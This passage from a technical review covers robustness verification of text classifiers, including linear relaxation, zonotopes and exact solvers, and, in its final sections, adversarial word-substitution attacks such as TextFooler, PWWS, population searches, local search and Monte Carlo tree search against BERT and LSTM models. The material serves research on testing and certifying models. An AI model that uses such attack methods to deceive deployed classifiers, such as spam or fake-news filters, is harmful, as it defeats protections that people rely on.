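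The claimed 16.7-point lead over interval training on IMDB has the same problem. It compares the two networks' accuracy under the PSO attack, 84.3% for GBM and 67.6% for interval training, so it shows that GBM resisted PSO better but not how much either method can prove. A different attack, PWWS, which takes its synonyms from the WordNet dictionary, reduced the GBM network's accuracy to 76.8%.

The S-GBT figure also needs correcting because Bouri and colleagues measured accuracy under attack only on 1,000 texts that the network had already classified correctly. This is why it can reach 90.7% when the network's clean accuracy is 63.3%. As a share of all texts, it is about 57%. The rows for the older methods repeat the 2025 results, for which Bouri and Saoud describe a random sample of test texts and mention no such filter. If those rows do include misclassified texts, GBM's 67.3% is about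 ten points better than S-GBT on this test, and the same conversion puts S-GBT below GBM in all twelve combinations of dataset, network and attack.

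## Lower bounds from linear relaxation, up to transformers

Intervals fail on the six-word text because they treat z₃ and z₄ as unrelated, although the two always move together. Linear relaxation keeps track of such relationships. It encloses every nonlinear function in the network between two linear functions, so a single linear function of the input embeddings bounds the margin. Terms that cancel in the network then also cancel in the bound. The verifier is still sound but incomplete, because the enclosing functions leave some slack.

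### Two lines around each ReLU

Suppose a verifier already has lower and upper limits l and u on the input z of a ReLU. If l ≥ 0, the unit is active over the whole region and ReLU(z) = z. If u ≤ 0, its output is always zero. In both cases the unit is linear over the region and needs no approximation.

An unsettled unit has l < 0 < u. Its graph bends upward at zero, so it never rises above the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u):

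ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

From below, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 will do:

ReLU(z) ≥ αz, for any α in [0, 1].

The chord is the tightest upper line, but the slope α of the lower line can be chosen. With l = −1 and u = 3, the area between the chord and the lower line is 6 for α = 0 and 2 for α = 1. A common rule picks whichever of these two slopes gives the smaller area, which is α = 1 when u is larger than |l| and α = 0 when it is smaller. This rule doesn't always give the best bound on the margin, because the best slope depends on the rest of the network. Every slope in the range gives a sound bound, so a program can also search for good slopes by gradient ascent on the final bound.

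Linear relaxation also bounds smooth functions between two lines. The exponential curves upward everywhere, so a chord bounds it from above and a tangent from below. On [0, 1], the chord and the tangent at z = 0.5 give 1.649z + 0.824 ≤ exp(z) ≤ 1.718z + 1. The sigmoid and tanh change curvature at zero, so the choice of lines depends on where the interval lies relative to zero.

### From the margin back to the words

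The calculation starts at the output, where the margin is a weighted sum of the last layer's values, and works backward. At an affine layer, the verifier substitutes the layer's formula. At a nonlinear unit, it substitutes the lower line if the unit's coefficient is positive and the upper line if it is negative. At the end only the embeddings remain:

margin(x) ≥ w·x + b, for every x in the region.

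Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds than intervals in the earlier example of sums and differences, where s = p + q, d = p − q, and the next layer computes (s + d)/2. Substitution gives (p + q + p − q)/2 = p, so the bounds stay at [−1, 1] however many such layers follow, whereas the interval bounds doubled in width each time.

The last step is to minimise the linear function over the perturbation set. For a ball of radius ε around the original embeddings x₀, the minimum has a closed form:

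w·x₀ + b − ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

With w = (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, the last term is 0.5 for p = 2, 0.7 for p = ∞ and 0.4 for p = 1. The limits l and u depend on ε, so finding the largest provable radius means repeating the whole calculation for different values of ε, usually by binary search.

Most of the computation goes into finding the limits l and u, which the verifier needs for every nonlinear unit before it can draw its lines. Running the backward calculation from each unit gives tight limits but is slow. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes faster methods that compute the inner limits with intervals, or with linear functions carried forward from the input, and use the backward calculation only for the margin. The paper's software library, auto_LiRPA, derives the bounds automatically from a network's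 code, whereas researchers previously had to work them out by hand for each architecture.

### The six-word text at one and two substitutions

Let a to f be 1 if the corresponding word is replaced and 0 if not. Then

z₁ = 3 − a − b − c, z₂ = −2 + 2d + 2e, z₃ = z₄ = 5 + 2f.

For one replacement, the limits from the interval calculation settle every ReLU, since z₂ never rises above zero and the other three values stay positive. Substitution gives

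margin = (3 − a − b − c) − 0 + (5 + 2f) − (5 + 2f) − 0.5 = 2.5 − a − b − c.

The two terms in f cancel. With one replacement the lowest value is 1.5, so radius 1 is proved. The interval bound was −0.5.

For two replacements, z₂ ranges over [−2, 2] and its ReLU is unsettled. The margin contains −2 ReLU(z₂), so the verifier needs the upper line, which is the chord (z₂ + 2)/2 = d + e. The bound becomes

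margin ≥ 2.5 − a − b − c − 2d − 2e.

Its minimum over two replacements is −1.5, reached by replacing D and E. The true minimum is also −1.5, so the proof correctly fails. Running the classifier on the text with this replacement confirms that the prediction flips, which proves R ≤ 1 and settles R = 1.

The chord is not exact everywhere; for D alone, it gives a margin of 0.5, although the true margin is 2.5. This slack matters when the inner limits are loose. If the verifier had taken its limits for one replacement from the box that lets every word change, z₂ would again range over [−2, 2], and the bound would drop from 1.5 to 0.5. This would still prove radius 1, whereas intervals over the same box gave −6.5.

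### Minimising over at most r substitutions

A linear bound makes it unnecessary to go through the combinations of substitutes, because it is a sum with one term per word. Xu and colleagues minimise it by dynamic programming, which solves a problem by extending the solutions of smaller ones. Let wᵢ be the coefficients for position i, φ(xᵢ) the embedding of the original word there, and g(i, j) the lowest value the bound can take over the first i words when j of them change. Then

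g(i, j) = min{ g(i−1, j) + wᵢ·φ(xᵢ), g(i−1, j−1) + min wᵢ·φ(s) },

where the inner minimum runs over the substitutes s of word i. The table starts with g(0, 0) = b, and the bound for at most r changes is the lowest entry in its last row with j ≤ r. For the six-word text with r = 2, with the original words' contributions already included in the starting value of 2.5, the table fills in as follows.

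| Words considered | None replaced | One replaced | Two replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 1.5 | – |
| A, B | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| A to C | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| A to D | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| A to E | 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| A to F | 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

Sorting the words by the largest drop each can cause gives the same answer. This is the easy linear case from the complexity table, applied to a bound on the network instead of the network itself.

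Xu and colleagues tested the method on sentiment classifiers for SST, allowing up to six words to be replaced from synonym lists. The table gives verified accuracy in percent. "Linear" means forward limits followed by a backward pass. The last two networks were trained on a linear bound whose inner limits came from intervals. Their figures are averages over five runs.

| Network and training | Verifier | Clean | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 6 words |
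|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ordinary | interval | 84.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| LSTM, ordinary | linear | 84.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transformer, ordinary | interval | 82.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Transformer, ordinary | linear | 82.0 | 65.0 | 51.2 | 44.5 | 38.7 |
| LSTM, trained on the bound | interval and linear | 79.4 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Transformer, trained on the bound | interval and linear | 78.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.4 |

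Linear relaxation improves the certificate for an ordinarily trained transformer from almost useless to substantial, but it certifies nothing for an ordinarily trained LSTM, even when only one word changes. The choice of method matters much less after training on a bound. With six changed words, networks trained on plain intervals reached 76.6% for the transformer and 76.2% for the LSTM. The transformer's gain of 0.8 points from linear relaxation is larger than the spread between runs, but the LSTM's gain of 0.4 points is well within it.

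The verified accuracy of the trained networks hardly depends on how many words may change. This may be partly because the inner limits come from an interval box, which lets every word change regardless of the budget. The networks also seem to have become insensitive to the listed synonyms in general. A transformer trained against a single substitution still had a verified accuracy of 77.1% against six.

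### Convolutions and LSTM gates

Two methods from 2019 adapted linear relaxation to architectures that predate transformers. One of them, CNN-Cert, by Boopathy and colleagues, relies on the fact that a convolution applies the same weights at every position. Propagating bounds backward through a convolutional layer is therefore also a convolution, and CNN-Cert computes it that way instead of writing the layer out as a huge matrix of mostly zeros. It also has linear bounds for pooling layers and for activation functions other than ReLU.

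POPQORN, by Ko and colleagues, handles recurrent networks. An LSTM gate multiplies the sigmoid of one number by the tanh of another, or by a number from the old state. This product has two inputs, so it has to be bounded by two planes instead of two lines. POPQORN finds the planes by gradient descent, then carries the bound back through the time steps to the words. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, considered this search too slow for transformers, which contain far more products than an LSTM.

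### Why attention is harder

Each attention score is the dot product of a query vector from one position and a key vector from another. A softmax turns the scores into weights, which then multiply the value vectors.

An ordinary layer multiplies uncertain numbers only by fixed weights, whereas attention multiplies them by each other, first queries by keys and then softmax weights by values. The effect of changing one factor depends on the other, so a line in one variable cannot bound the product.

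Softmax contains a division in which both the numerator and the denominator are uncertain. Shi and colleagues bound each exponential by two lines, sum these bounds to bound the denominator, bound its reciprocal by two more lines, and treat the division as multiplication by that reciprocal. Each step adds some slack, and as with intervals, the separate bounds on the weights allow combinations that don't sum to one.

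Attention also makes every output position depend on every input position, so for a text of n words, a fully backward calculation has to track n² pairs of positions for each pair of layers. Shi and colleagues avoid this by computing bounds forward through the attention layers. These bounds are linear functions of only the few changed words, and the backward calculation switches to them when it reaches an attention layer. This divides the number of coefficient matrices by about n. In their tests on Yelp, with small transformers and the ℓ₂ distance, the fully backward method certified an average radius of 0.947 in 140 seconds, the combined method certified 0.946 in 26 seconds, and the fully forward method certified only 0.599 in 12 seconds.

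### Two planes above a product and two below

Let x lie in [l_x, u_x] and y in [l_y, u_y]. The differences x − l_x, u_x − x, y − l_y and u_y − y are never negative, and neither is the product of any two of them. Expanding (x − l_x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 and (u_x − x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 gives two upper planes:

xy ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y,
xy ≤ l_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·l_y.

Expanding (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 and (u_x − x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 gives two lower planes:

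xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y,
xy ≥ u_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·u_y.

For x in [−1, 2] and y in [3, 4], the upper planes are U₁ = 4x − y + 4 and U₂ = 3x + 2y − 6, and the lower planes are 3x − y + 3 and 4x + 2y − 8. The table compares the upper planes with the true product.

| Point (x, y) | xy | U₁ | U₂ | Average of U₁ and U₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 3) | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| (2, 4) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
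| (−1, 4) | −4 | −4 | −1 | −2.5 |
| (2, 3) | 6 | 9 | 6 | 7.5 |
| centre (0.5, 3.5) | 1.75 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Each plane is exact at three corners and off by 3 at the fourth, and both have an average gap of 0.75 over the rectangle. Which one is better depends on what the network does with the product next. Suppose a later layer computes xy − 3x, which is at most 2 on this rectangle. Replacing xy with U₂ gives 2y − 6, whose maximum is also 2, while U₁ gives x − y + 4, whose maximum is 3. If the layer computes xy − 4x instead, the true maximum is 1. U₁ gives this maximum exactly, while U₂ gives 3.

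Using the smaller of U₁ and U₂ at every point would give a tighter bound than either alone, but that bound is only piecewise linear. Carrying both planes through all later products would make the number of cases grow exponentially. Shi and colleagues therefore use U₁ and the first lower plane everywhere, which requires no search.

### How far the first transformer bounds reached

Shi and colleagues computed certified radii for transformers of one to three layers on ten test sentences from each dataset. To get an upper bound for comparison, they tried every vocabulary word at each position and took the distance to the nearest one that flips the label. The table shows average ℓ₂ radii for perturbations of one word's embedding.

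| Data and layers | Interval lower bound | Linear lower bound | Upper bound | Linear as share of upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp, 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| Yelp, 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |
| SST, 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST, 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
| SST, 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |

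Interval bounds are useless for these networks, shrinking by a factor of several hundred or more with each layer. Linear bounds are far larger, but they also shrink with depth, while the upper bounds hardly change. This suggests that the linear bounds get looser with depth, not that deeper networks are more fragile. In ℓ₁ distance, the linear bounds are an even smaller share of the upper bounds, 2% on Yelp and 13% on SST at three layers. Part of each gap comes from the upper bound, because a point that is not a word may flip the label at a smaller distance.

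When two words can be perturbed, the average ℓ₂ radius for a three-layer model is 0.035 on Yelp and 0.083 on SST. The upper bound was impractical to compute here because it would require trying every pair of words in the vocabulary.

These transformers differ from standard ones only in their layer normalisation. Shi and colleagues removed the step that divides each vector by its standard deviation because it loosens the bounds. Clean accuracy stayed about the same.

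Even loose certified radii can help identify which words matter to a model. Shi and colleagues ranked the words of 100 SST sentences by certified radius, assuming that the word with the smallest radius is the most important. SST includes human sentiment ratings for words, from 0 to 4 with 2 as neutral. The words ranked least important were on average 0.01 away from neutral, compared with 0.40 when words were ranked by gradients.

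### Zonotopes

*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) presents DeepT, which replaces the pairs of planes with zonotopes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as all the points reached from a centre by moving along each of a set of directions, called generators, by any amount between −1 and 1. In the six-word text with one replacement, z₃ and z₄ both equal 6 + η, with η in [−1, 1]. Because they share η, their difference is exactly zero, so a zonotope preserves the cancellation, as linear bounds do. Affine layers map a zonotope to another zonotope without loss.

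Products do cause a loss. The ranges in the last example correspond to x = 0.5 + 1.5η₁ and y = 3.5 + 0.5η₂, so

xy = 1.75 + 5.25η₁ + 0.25η₂ + 0.75η₁η₂.

The last term is not linear, so the basic remedy replaces η₁η₂ with a new variable η₃ that ranges freely over [−1, 1]. In terms of x and y, the resulting upper bound is 3.5x + 0.5y − 1, the average of U₁ and U₂.

DeepT uses a "multi-norm" version of the zonotope, in which some of the variables have a joint limit. An ordinary zonotope suits ℓ∞ balls, where the coordinates vary independently, and the joint limit extends it to ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ balls. Each product adds variables, so DeepT has to reduce their number during the calculation. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, mention this reduction as one of DeepT's techniques, along with a constraint that makes the softmax weights sum to one again.

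In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) write that DeepT is much more efficient than backward linear bounds but gives no better verification results, so they treat the 2020 planes as the method to improve on.

### Blending the planes

Any weighted average of two valid upper planes is also a valid upper plane. With a weight α between 0 and 1,

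U = (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂,

and likewise for the lower planes. Two papers from 2026 use this freedom to fit the planes to the text and radius under test.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, call their method BuFFeT. They derive the blend by writing the smaller of the two upper planes with a ReLU:

min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂).

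Replacing this ReLU with its lower line α(U₁ − U₂) gives the blend above. The weight α is the free lower slope from the start of this section, so methods for choosing that slope also work for choosing α. Setting α = 0 gives the plane that Shi and colleagues used.

The simpler version, r-BuFFeT, applies the area rule. It computes the range [l, u] of U₁ − U₂ and sets α to 0 if |l| is larger than u and to 1 if u is larger. But if the range comes only from the separate limits on x and y, as in the paper's formulas, then u = (u_x − l_x)(u_y − l_y) and l = −u, so the rule always ends in a tie. In the numerical example, U₁ − U₂ = x − 3y + 10, which runs from −3 to 3. The rule can select one plane over the other only if the range accounts for how x and y depend on the same input. The results of r-BuFFeT differ from the baseline's, so the program presumably uses such a tighter range.

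The stronger version, o-BuFFeT, adjusts all the weights by gradient steps to raise the lower bound on the margin, and stops as soon as the bound is positive. Every intermediate setting of the weights gives a valid lower bound, so stopping early cannot produce a false proof.

Liu and colleagues compared both versions with the 2020 method on ten networks, using 140 verification tasks for each. For each of the SST and Yelp datasets, they used four transformers, with one, two, three and six layers, and TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model distilled from BERT. Each task allowed one word's embedding to move within an ℓ₁ ball, and they measured the largest radius at which each method could prove robustness.

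The methods performed almost equally at one layer, but the advantage over the baseline grew with depth. At six layers, the radius was up to 1.8 times the baseline's with the rule and up to 3.6 times with the gradient search. For TinyBERT, the largest ratio was about 2.7. These ratios come from the best individual tasks. The median for o-BuFFeT was also higher than for r-BuFFeT throughout.

The gradient search is slow because each step takes about as long as one run of the baseline. The table gives the average time per task in seconds, measured on two GPUs.

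| Network | Baseline | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 |
| SST, 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 |
| SST, 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 |
| SST, TinyBERT | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 |
| Yelp, 6 layers | 8.05 | 9.43 | 673.42 |
| Yelp, TinyBERT | 2.29 | 3.34 | 175.38 |

Across all ten networks, o-BuFFeT took between 33 and 97 times as long as the baseline, and r-BuFFeT at most 1.7 times as long.

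Both versions sometimes prove less than the baseline. r-BuFFeT did so in a few tasks with the six-layer Yelp network and with TinyBERT, and o-BuFFeT did so in one task with the three-layer Yelp network. The search starts from random weights, which can be much worse than the baseline's. In one run it took about 100 steps to prove the given radius and about 600 to exceed the baseline's margin. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from the baseline's weights in future. If the program also kept the best bound it found, it would never do worse than the baseline at a given radius.

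Huang, Wei and colleagues arrived at the same blend by a different argument. Shi and colleagues had chosen their planes to minimise the average gap over the rectangle, but a proof depends on the gap at the worst input, where the margin is lowest. All blends of the two planes have the same average gap, so a program can search among them for the best final bound without increasing that average.

They also tried curved bounds. For each product, they constructed the convex quadratic function below xy with the smallest average gap. This gap is two thirds of a plane's, or 0.5 instead of 0.75 in the example above. The tangent plane at any point of this function is also a valid lower bound, and the program searches for the best point. The tangent plane at the centre is the average of the two lower planes.

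The experiments covered networks of up to three layers, using 60 sentence positions from Yelp and 50 from SST. Blending raised the average certified radius in every setting, by 0.3% to 10%. With three layers, the average ℓ₂ radius rose from 0.130 to 0.142 on Yelp and from 0.271 to 0.279 on SST. The tangent method gained less and did worse than the baseline on one-layer SST networks. One query on a three-layer network took up to 100 seconds, compared with up to 21 for the baseline, and each radius needed about 15 queries.

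One of the two new methods gave the largest radius in more than 85% of cases. The paper's introduction instead describes 85% as the share of previously unverifiable instances that the method can verify.

On average, choosing better planes helps only a little on shallow networks. The large gains appear in individual tasks at six layers, where the baseline is weakest. Neither paper reports an upper bound next to its radii, so we can't tell from the improvement how much of the gap to the true radius remains. If a lower bound starts at 2% of the upper bound, as on Yelp at three layers in ℓ₁ distance, even the factor of 3.6 would raise it to only about 7%.

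### Exact verification of a small transformer

Liao and colleagues compute the maximal safe radius itself, without relaxation. They replace softmax with sparsemax, which also produces weights that sum to one but is piecewise linear and can set weights to exactly zero. For two positions with scores t and 0, sparsemax gives the first a weight of (t + 1)/2, cut off at 0 and 1. The network then consists of linear pieces and products, which an optimisation program can represent exactly. Binary variables indicate which piece applies, and quadratic constraints express the products. The solver minimises the distance to the original input, subject to the label changing.

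The network takes driving data rather than text. It receives 14 measurements at each of ten time steps and predicts whether a car is about to leave its lane. It has one layer and two attention heads, and the paper reports that its networks have about 1,600 neurons. Although the perturbation may change only the last time step, the optimization problem has about 2,500 binary variables and 700 quadratic constraints.

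Without any speed-up, the solver took an average of 2,367 seconds on five samples and did not finish all of them within its one-hour limit. Two additions reduced the average to 223 seconds. One computes interval bounds on the sparsemax weights in advance. The other searches outward in shells, first for a flip at a distance of up to 0.01, then between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on. If time runs out, the shells already searched without finding a flip still provide a lower bound.

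When two networks are compared using exact robustness values, a difference between them can't be due to one being easier to verify. Liao and colleagues compared the transformer with a similar-sized ReLU network on 60 inputs. The transformer was more accurate overall, but it was more robust on only 26 inputs and less robust on 32.

### Model sizes and numbers of changed words

| Work | Largest networks | Positions that may change | Allowed change |
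|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | LSTM and transformer for SST | up to 6 | words from a list |
| Shi and colleagues | 3 layers, width 256 to 512 | 1 or 2 | ball |
| Huang, Wei and colleagues | 3 layers, width 256 to 512 | 1, with some tests of 2 | ball |
| Liu and colleagues | 6 layers of width 512; TinyBERT with 4 layers | 1 | ℓ₁ ball |
| Liao and colleagues | 1 layer, about 1,600 neurons | 1 time step | ball, exact radius |

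None of these proofs covers the usual 12-layer BERT. In 2020 Shi and colleagues called such models too challenging to verify tightly, and in 2026 Huang, Wei and colleagues still stopped at three layers, citing the limits of current techniques and of their hardware. Of the models in the table, TinyBERT is the closest to one in practical use.

The number of changed words is also limited. From the second layer onward, a change to one word affects every position, so Huang, Wei and colleagues conclude that their method can handle changes everywhere. This is true of the inner layers, but those changes all come from a single word. When several words can change independently, the region is much larger, and they report that the certified radius becomes very small with more than three changed words.

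Proofs for single words also cannot be combined to cover changes to two words, because two replacements that are safe alone can flip the label together, as D and E do. For a 20-word sentence, a verifier needs 20 proofs to cover a change to any one word, one per position, and another 190 to cover changes to any two, one per pair.

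## Upper bounds: searching for the fewest changes that flip the label

An upper bound needs only one text that flips the label, whereas a lower bound needs a proof about every text in the perturbation set. If changing d words flips the label, then R ≤ d − 1, and one run of the classifier confirms the flip. The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker found the text, so a search can use guesses, random sampling or rules of thumb. It doesn't depend on the model's architecture either, so attacks give upper bounds even for the usual 12-layer BERT, which none of the linear relaxations in the last section covers.

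A failed attack doesn't prove that the label is stable unless it tried every variant, because the search may have missed a flip. When Huang and colleagues compared HotFlip with full enumeration on SST characters, missed flips accounted for a gap of 49 points. When a search finds no flip for a word, La Malfa and colleagues record a placeholder instead of a measured bound, using the diameter of the embedding space (the distance between its two farthest points).

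### Finding any flip and finding a small one

Most attacks try to maximise an objective, such as one minus the probability of the correct class, and stop as soon as the label changes. They usually limit the number of replaced words only with a cap, often 25% of the text. Under that cap, flipping the label of a 215-word review by replacing 40 words counts as much of a success as flipping it by replacing two. But replacing 40 words proves only that R ≤ 39, while replacing two proves the much tighter bound R ≤ 1. An attack designed for upper bounds therefore has two goals, which Yang and colleagues state as changing the label and replacing as few words as possible.

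An attack needs substitution sets and a way to search their combinations. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* points out that these two parts are independent, so any search method can run on any substitution sets. A fair comparison of search methods has to use the same sets, because larger sets give every method more label flips to find.

### Greedy word ranking

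TextFooler and PWWS are the best-known greedy attacks, and *RTD-Guard* (2026) still uses both to test a defence. They follow the same procedure:

1. Score every word by how much the prediction seems to depend on it. PWWS combines this with the effect of swapping in a synonym.
2. Sort the words by score.
3. Go down the list and give each word its most damaging substitute, until the label flips.

The search takes little compute because the number of classifier runs grows with the number of words and substitutes, not with the number of combinations. TextFooler's search needs about 128 runs for a sentence from MR.

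On the six-word text, replacing A, B or C alone lowers the margin by 1, and replacing D, E or F alone leaves it unchanged. A greedy search therefore replaces A, B and C first, and the margin falls from 2.5 to 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The label flips after three changes, which proves R ≤ 2, although the true radius is 1.

An attacker can sometimes improve such a result by putting original words back. *SEP-Attack* (2026) includes a step that tests the effect of restoring each replaced word and then restores the less important ones. Here, restoring any one of A, B and C raises the margin to 0.5 and undoes the flip, so this step can't reduce the number of changes below three.

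This happens because neither D nor E has an effect on its own. Updating the ranking after every step would not help, because changing either one alone still has no apparent effect after A and B have changed. To find the smaller flip, a search has to replace one of them without visible benefit and then try the other.

### When greedy search is nearly optimal

Let f(S) be the score of the wrong label after the attacker replaces the words in S. The function is submodular if a word never helps more when added to a larger set than when added to a smaller one:

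f(X ∪ {e}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {e}) − f(Y), for X contained in Y and e outside Y.

The earlier guarantee that m greedy replacements reach at least 63% of the best possible score depends on this assumption of diminishing returns. Lei and colleagues give conditions under which two simple kinds of network satisfy the assumption.

For a recurrent network, the state must be a single number, the weights on the state and the output must be positive, and the activation function must be non-decreasing and concave. ReLU does not qualify because its slope increases at zero, and tanh qualifies only for positive inputs.

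For a CNN, the windows must not overlap, every allowed replacement must raise the input of every filter, and the output must add up the filters' highest values with non-negative weights. These conditions are not sufficient, because a window can contain several words. Suppose D and E share a window whose only filter computes z₂ = −2 + 2d + 2e, and the wrong label's score is 2 ReLU(z₂). Both replacements raise z₂ and the weight is positive, so all the conditions hold. Replacing E alone adds nothing to the score, but replacing it after D adds 4. The claim is true if each window covers one word with one substitute, but the CNNs in the paper's experiments use windows of three words.

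Real classifiers almost never satisfy the definition exactly. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* tested 100 texts each from AG News, SST and IMDB, and only one of the 300 had a submodular objective. A single tiny violation is enough to fail the test, so this result does not show how badly greedy search performs. In the paper's BERT example, one replacement raises the probability of the wrong label by 2.9 millionths on its own and by 4.8 millionths after another replacement has been made. An interaction this small hardly matters to an attacker, unlike the one between D and E, which decides the result.

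### Replacing several words at once

Lei and colleagues also designed an attack that can detect joint effects. At each step, it uses the gradient to pick the five words the score is most sensitive to, tries every combination of their substitutes, and keeps the best one. The table compares its success rates, in percent, with those of two other searches on the same CNNs and word lists. News contains real and fake news articles, and Trec07p contains emails labelled as spam or ordinary mail.

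| Data and share of words allowed to change | Gradient alone | Greedy, one word at a time | Five words at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5% | 9.9 | 26.2 | 39.7 |
| News, 20% | 12.8 | 28.4 | 45.4 |
| Trec07p, 5% | 0.9 | 5.1 | 12.9 |
| Trec07p, 20% | 3.4 | 24.9 | 45.3 |
| Yelp, 5% | 4.2 | 12.7 | 20.7 |
| Yelp, 20% | 9.1 | 45.0 | 55.9 |

Part of the advantage may come from the test setup. The CNNs used dropout during the attack, randomly switching off 5% of their units on each run. Lei and colleagues note that this noise can hide the effect of a single replacement, while the combined effect of five is easier to detect.

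The six-word text also shows that this attack is designed to flip the label, not to minimize the number of changes. The gradient is zero for D and E because the ReLU on z₂ is inactive, and zero for F because its two effects cancel. The attack would select A, B and C, then fill the remaining two places from D, E and F, which tie at zero. If it chose D and E, the 32 combinations it tries would include the smallest flip, but it would keep the combination with the lowest margin. That combination replaces all five words, has a margin of −4.5, and proves only that R ≤ 4.

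### Populations and local search

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of changed texts. In each round it favours the texts with the best scores, combines words from pairs of them to make new texts, and adds random replacements. Particle swarm optimisation also keeps a population, but moves each text towards the best version of itself so far and towards the best text in the whole population. Both can find D and E together because they don't require each replacement to help on its own. However, of the 22 variants of the six-word text that flip the label, only one has two changes, so a flip found at random will usually change more words than necessary.

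*Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* proposes a local search that works on a single text. At each step, the search considers replacing another word, restoring a replaced word, or doing both, and makes the move that improves the score most. It stops when no move improves the score. The next table shows success rates and average numbers of classifier runs. In each row, both searches use the same word lists on texts of 10 to 100 words, and a flip that changes more than 25% of the words counts as a failure.

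| Data and model | Original search | Success (%) | Runs | Success with local search (%) | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, BERT | TextFooler's ranking | 78.6 | 128 | 92.9 | 614 |
| IMDB, bidirectional LSTM | PWWS's ranking | 87.8 | 153 | 92.3 | 579 |
| IMDB, LSTM | genetic | 94.6 | 2,257 | 99.3 | 665 |
| SST, BERT | particle swarm | 89.4 | 1,642 | 89.6 | 344 |
| IMDB, BERT | particle swarm | 94.8 | 5,375 | 94.2 | 4,332 |

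In the first row, local search flipped the label on 14.3 percentage points more of the MR sentences than TextFooler did, so TextFooler's greedy ranking must have missed a flip in at least 14.3% of those sentences.

The paper also proves that when local search is run on a submodular objective, either the final text or the one that makes exactly the opposite choices reaches at least a third of the best possible score. The bound gets weaker the further the objective is from submodular. Like the guarantee for greedy search, this guarantee applies to the score, not the number of changes.

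On the six-word text, local search also replaces A, B and C and stops when the label flips. Even if it continued, no single move would lower the margin below −0.5, although replacing both D and E as well would lower it to −4.5. The full algorithm would then compare this text with the opposite choice, which replaces only D, E and F and gives a margin of −1.5. Restoring F would leave D and E, the smallest set of replacements that flips the label. But this comparison is possible only because each word has a single substitute. If words had several substitutes, the opposite choice would usually assign more than one to the same word.

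### Monte Carlo tree search

La Malfa and colleagues search the combinations of replaced words with Monte Carlo tree search, which they adapted to word embeddings. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) had used the same algorithm to compute upper bounds for image classifiers in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. The root of the tree is the original text, and each level down replaces one more word, so the depth of a vertex equals the number of replaced words. A vertex specifies which words change but not their substitutes.

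The search repeats four steps:

1. *Select.* Choose the vertex v at the edge of the tree with the highest value of Q(v)/N(v) + α√(2 ln N(v′)/N(v)). Here Q(v) measures how far the network's confidence fell, N counts visits, v′ is the parent of v, and α was set to 0.5.
2. *Expand.* Add a vertex below v for each word that v does not already replace.
3. *Simulate.* For each new vertex, try 1,000 random choices of substitutes and save every text that changes the label.
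4. *Backpropagate.* Update the statistics of all the vertices on the path back to the root.

The first term of the selection rule favours words that have already proved damaging. The second grows when the search visits a vertex's siblings but not the vertex itself, so the search eventually tries words it has passed over. On the six-word text, the search would first explore below A, B or C, but would later reach D and try E beneath it. The search can continue after the first flip and saves every flip it finds, so the attacker can choose the one with the fewest changes.

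La Malfa and colleagues first considered measuring Q by the average fall in confidence over all simulations. With many simulations, a single effective substitute may barely change the average, so they used the largest fall instead, which worked slightly better.

The substitutes come from the 1,000 or 10,000 nearest words in the embedding, compared with five or eight synonyms per word in other studies. A part-of-speech filter then removes substitutes that do not fit the grammar of the sentence. It usually requires a noun for a noun, but accepts some other combinations, such as an adjective for a noun. In one of the remaining flips, replacing "art" with "graffiti" in "this is art paying homage to art" changes the label from positive to negative. Because the filter does not check meaning, a flip that passes it may not be a real error.

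The tree quickly becomes too large to explore fully. For a 49-word news item, the first level alone takes 49,000 classifier runs, and running 1,000 simulations for each of the 1,176 pairs of words would take almost 1.2 million more. Even then, the search would try at most 0.1% of the million combinations for a pair of words with 1,000 candidates each.

In theory, the probability of choosing a suboptimal replacement tends to zero as the number of simulations approaches infinity, but a failed search of ordinary length is still not a proof. Wu and colleagues state that their version converges once it has explored the whole tree, which they estimate at roughly 1000²⁰ nodes for small images.

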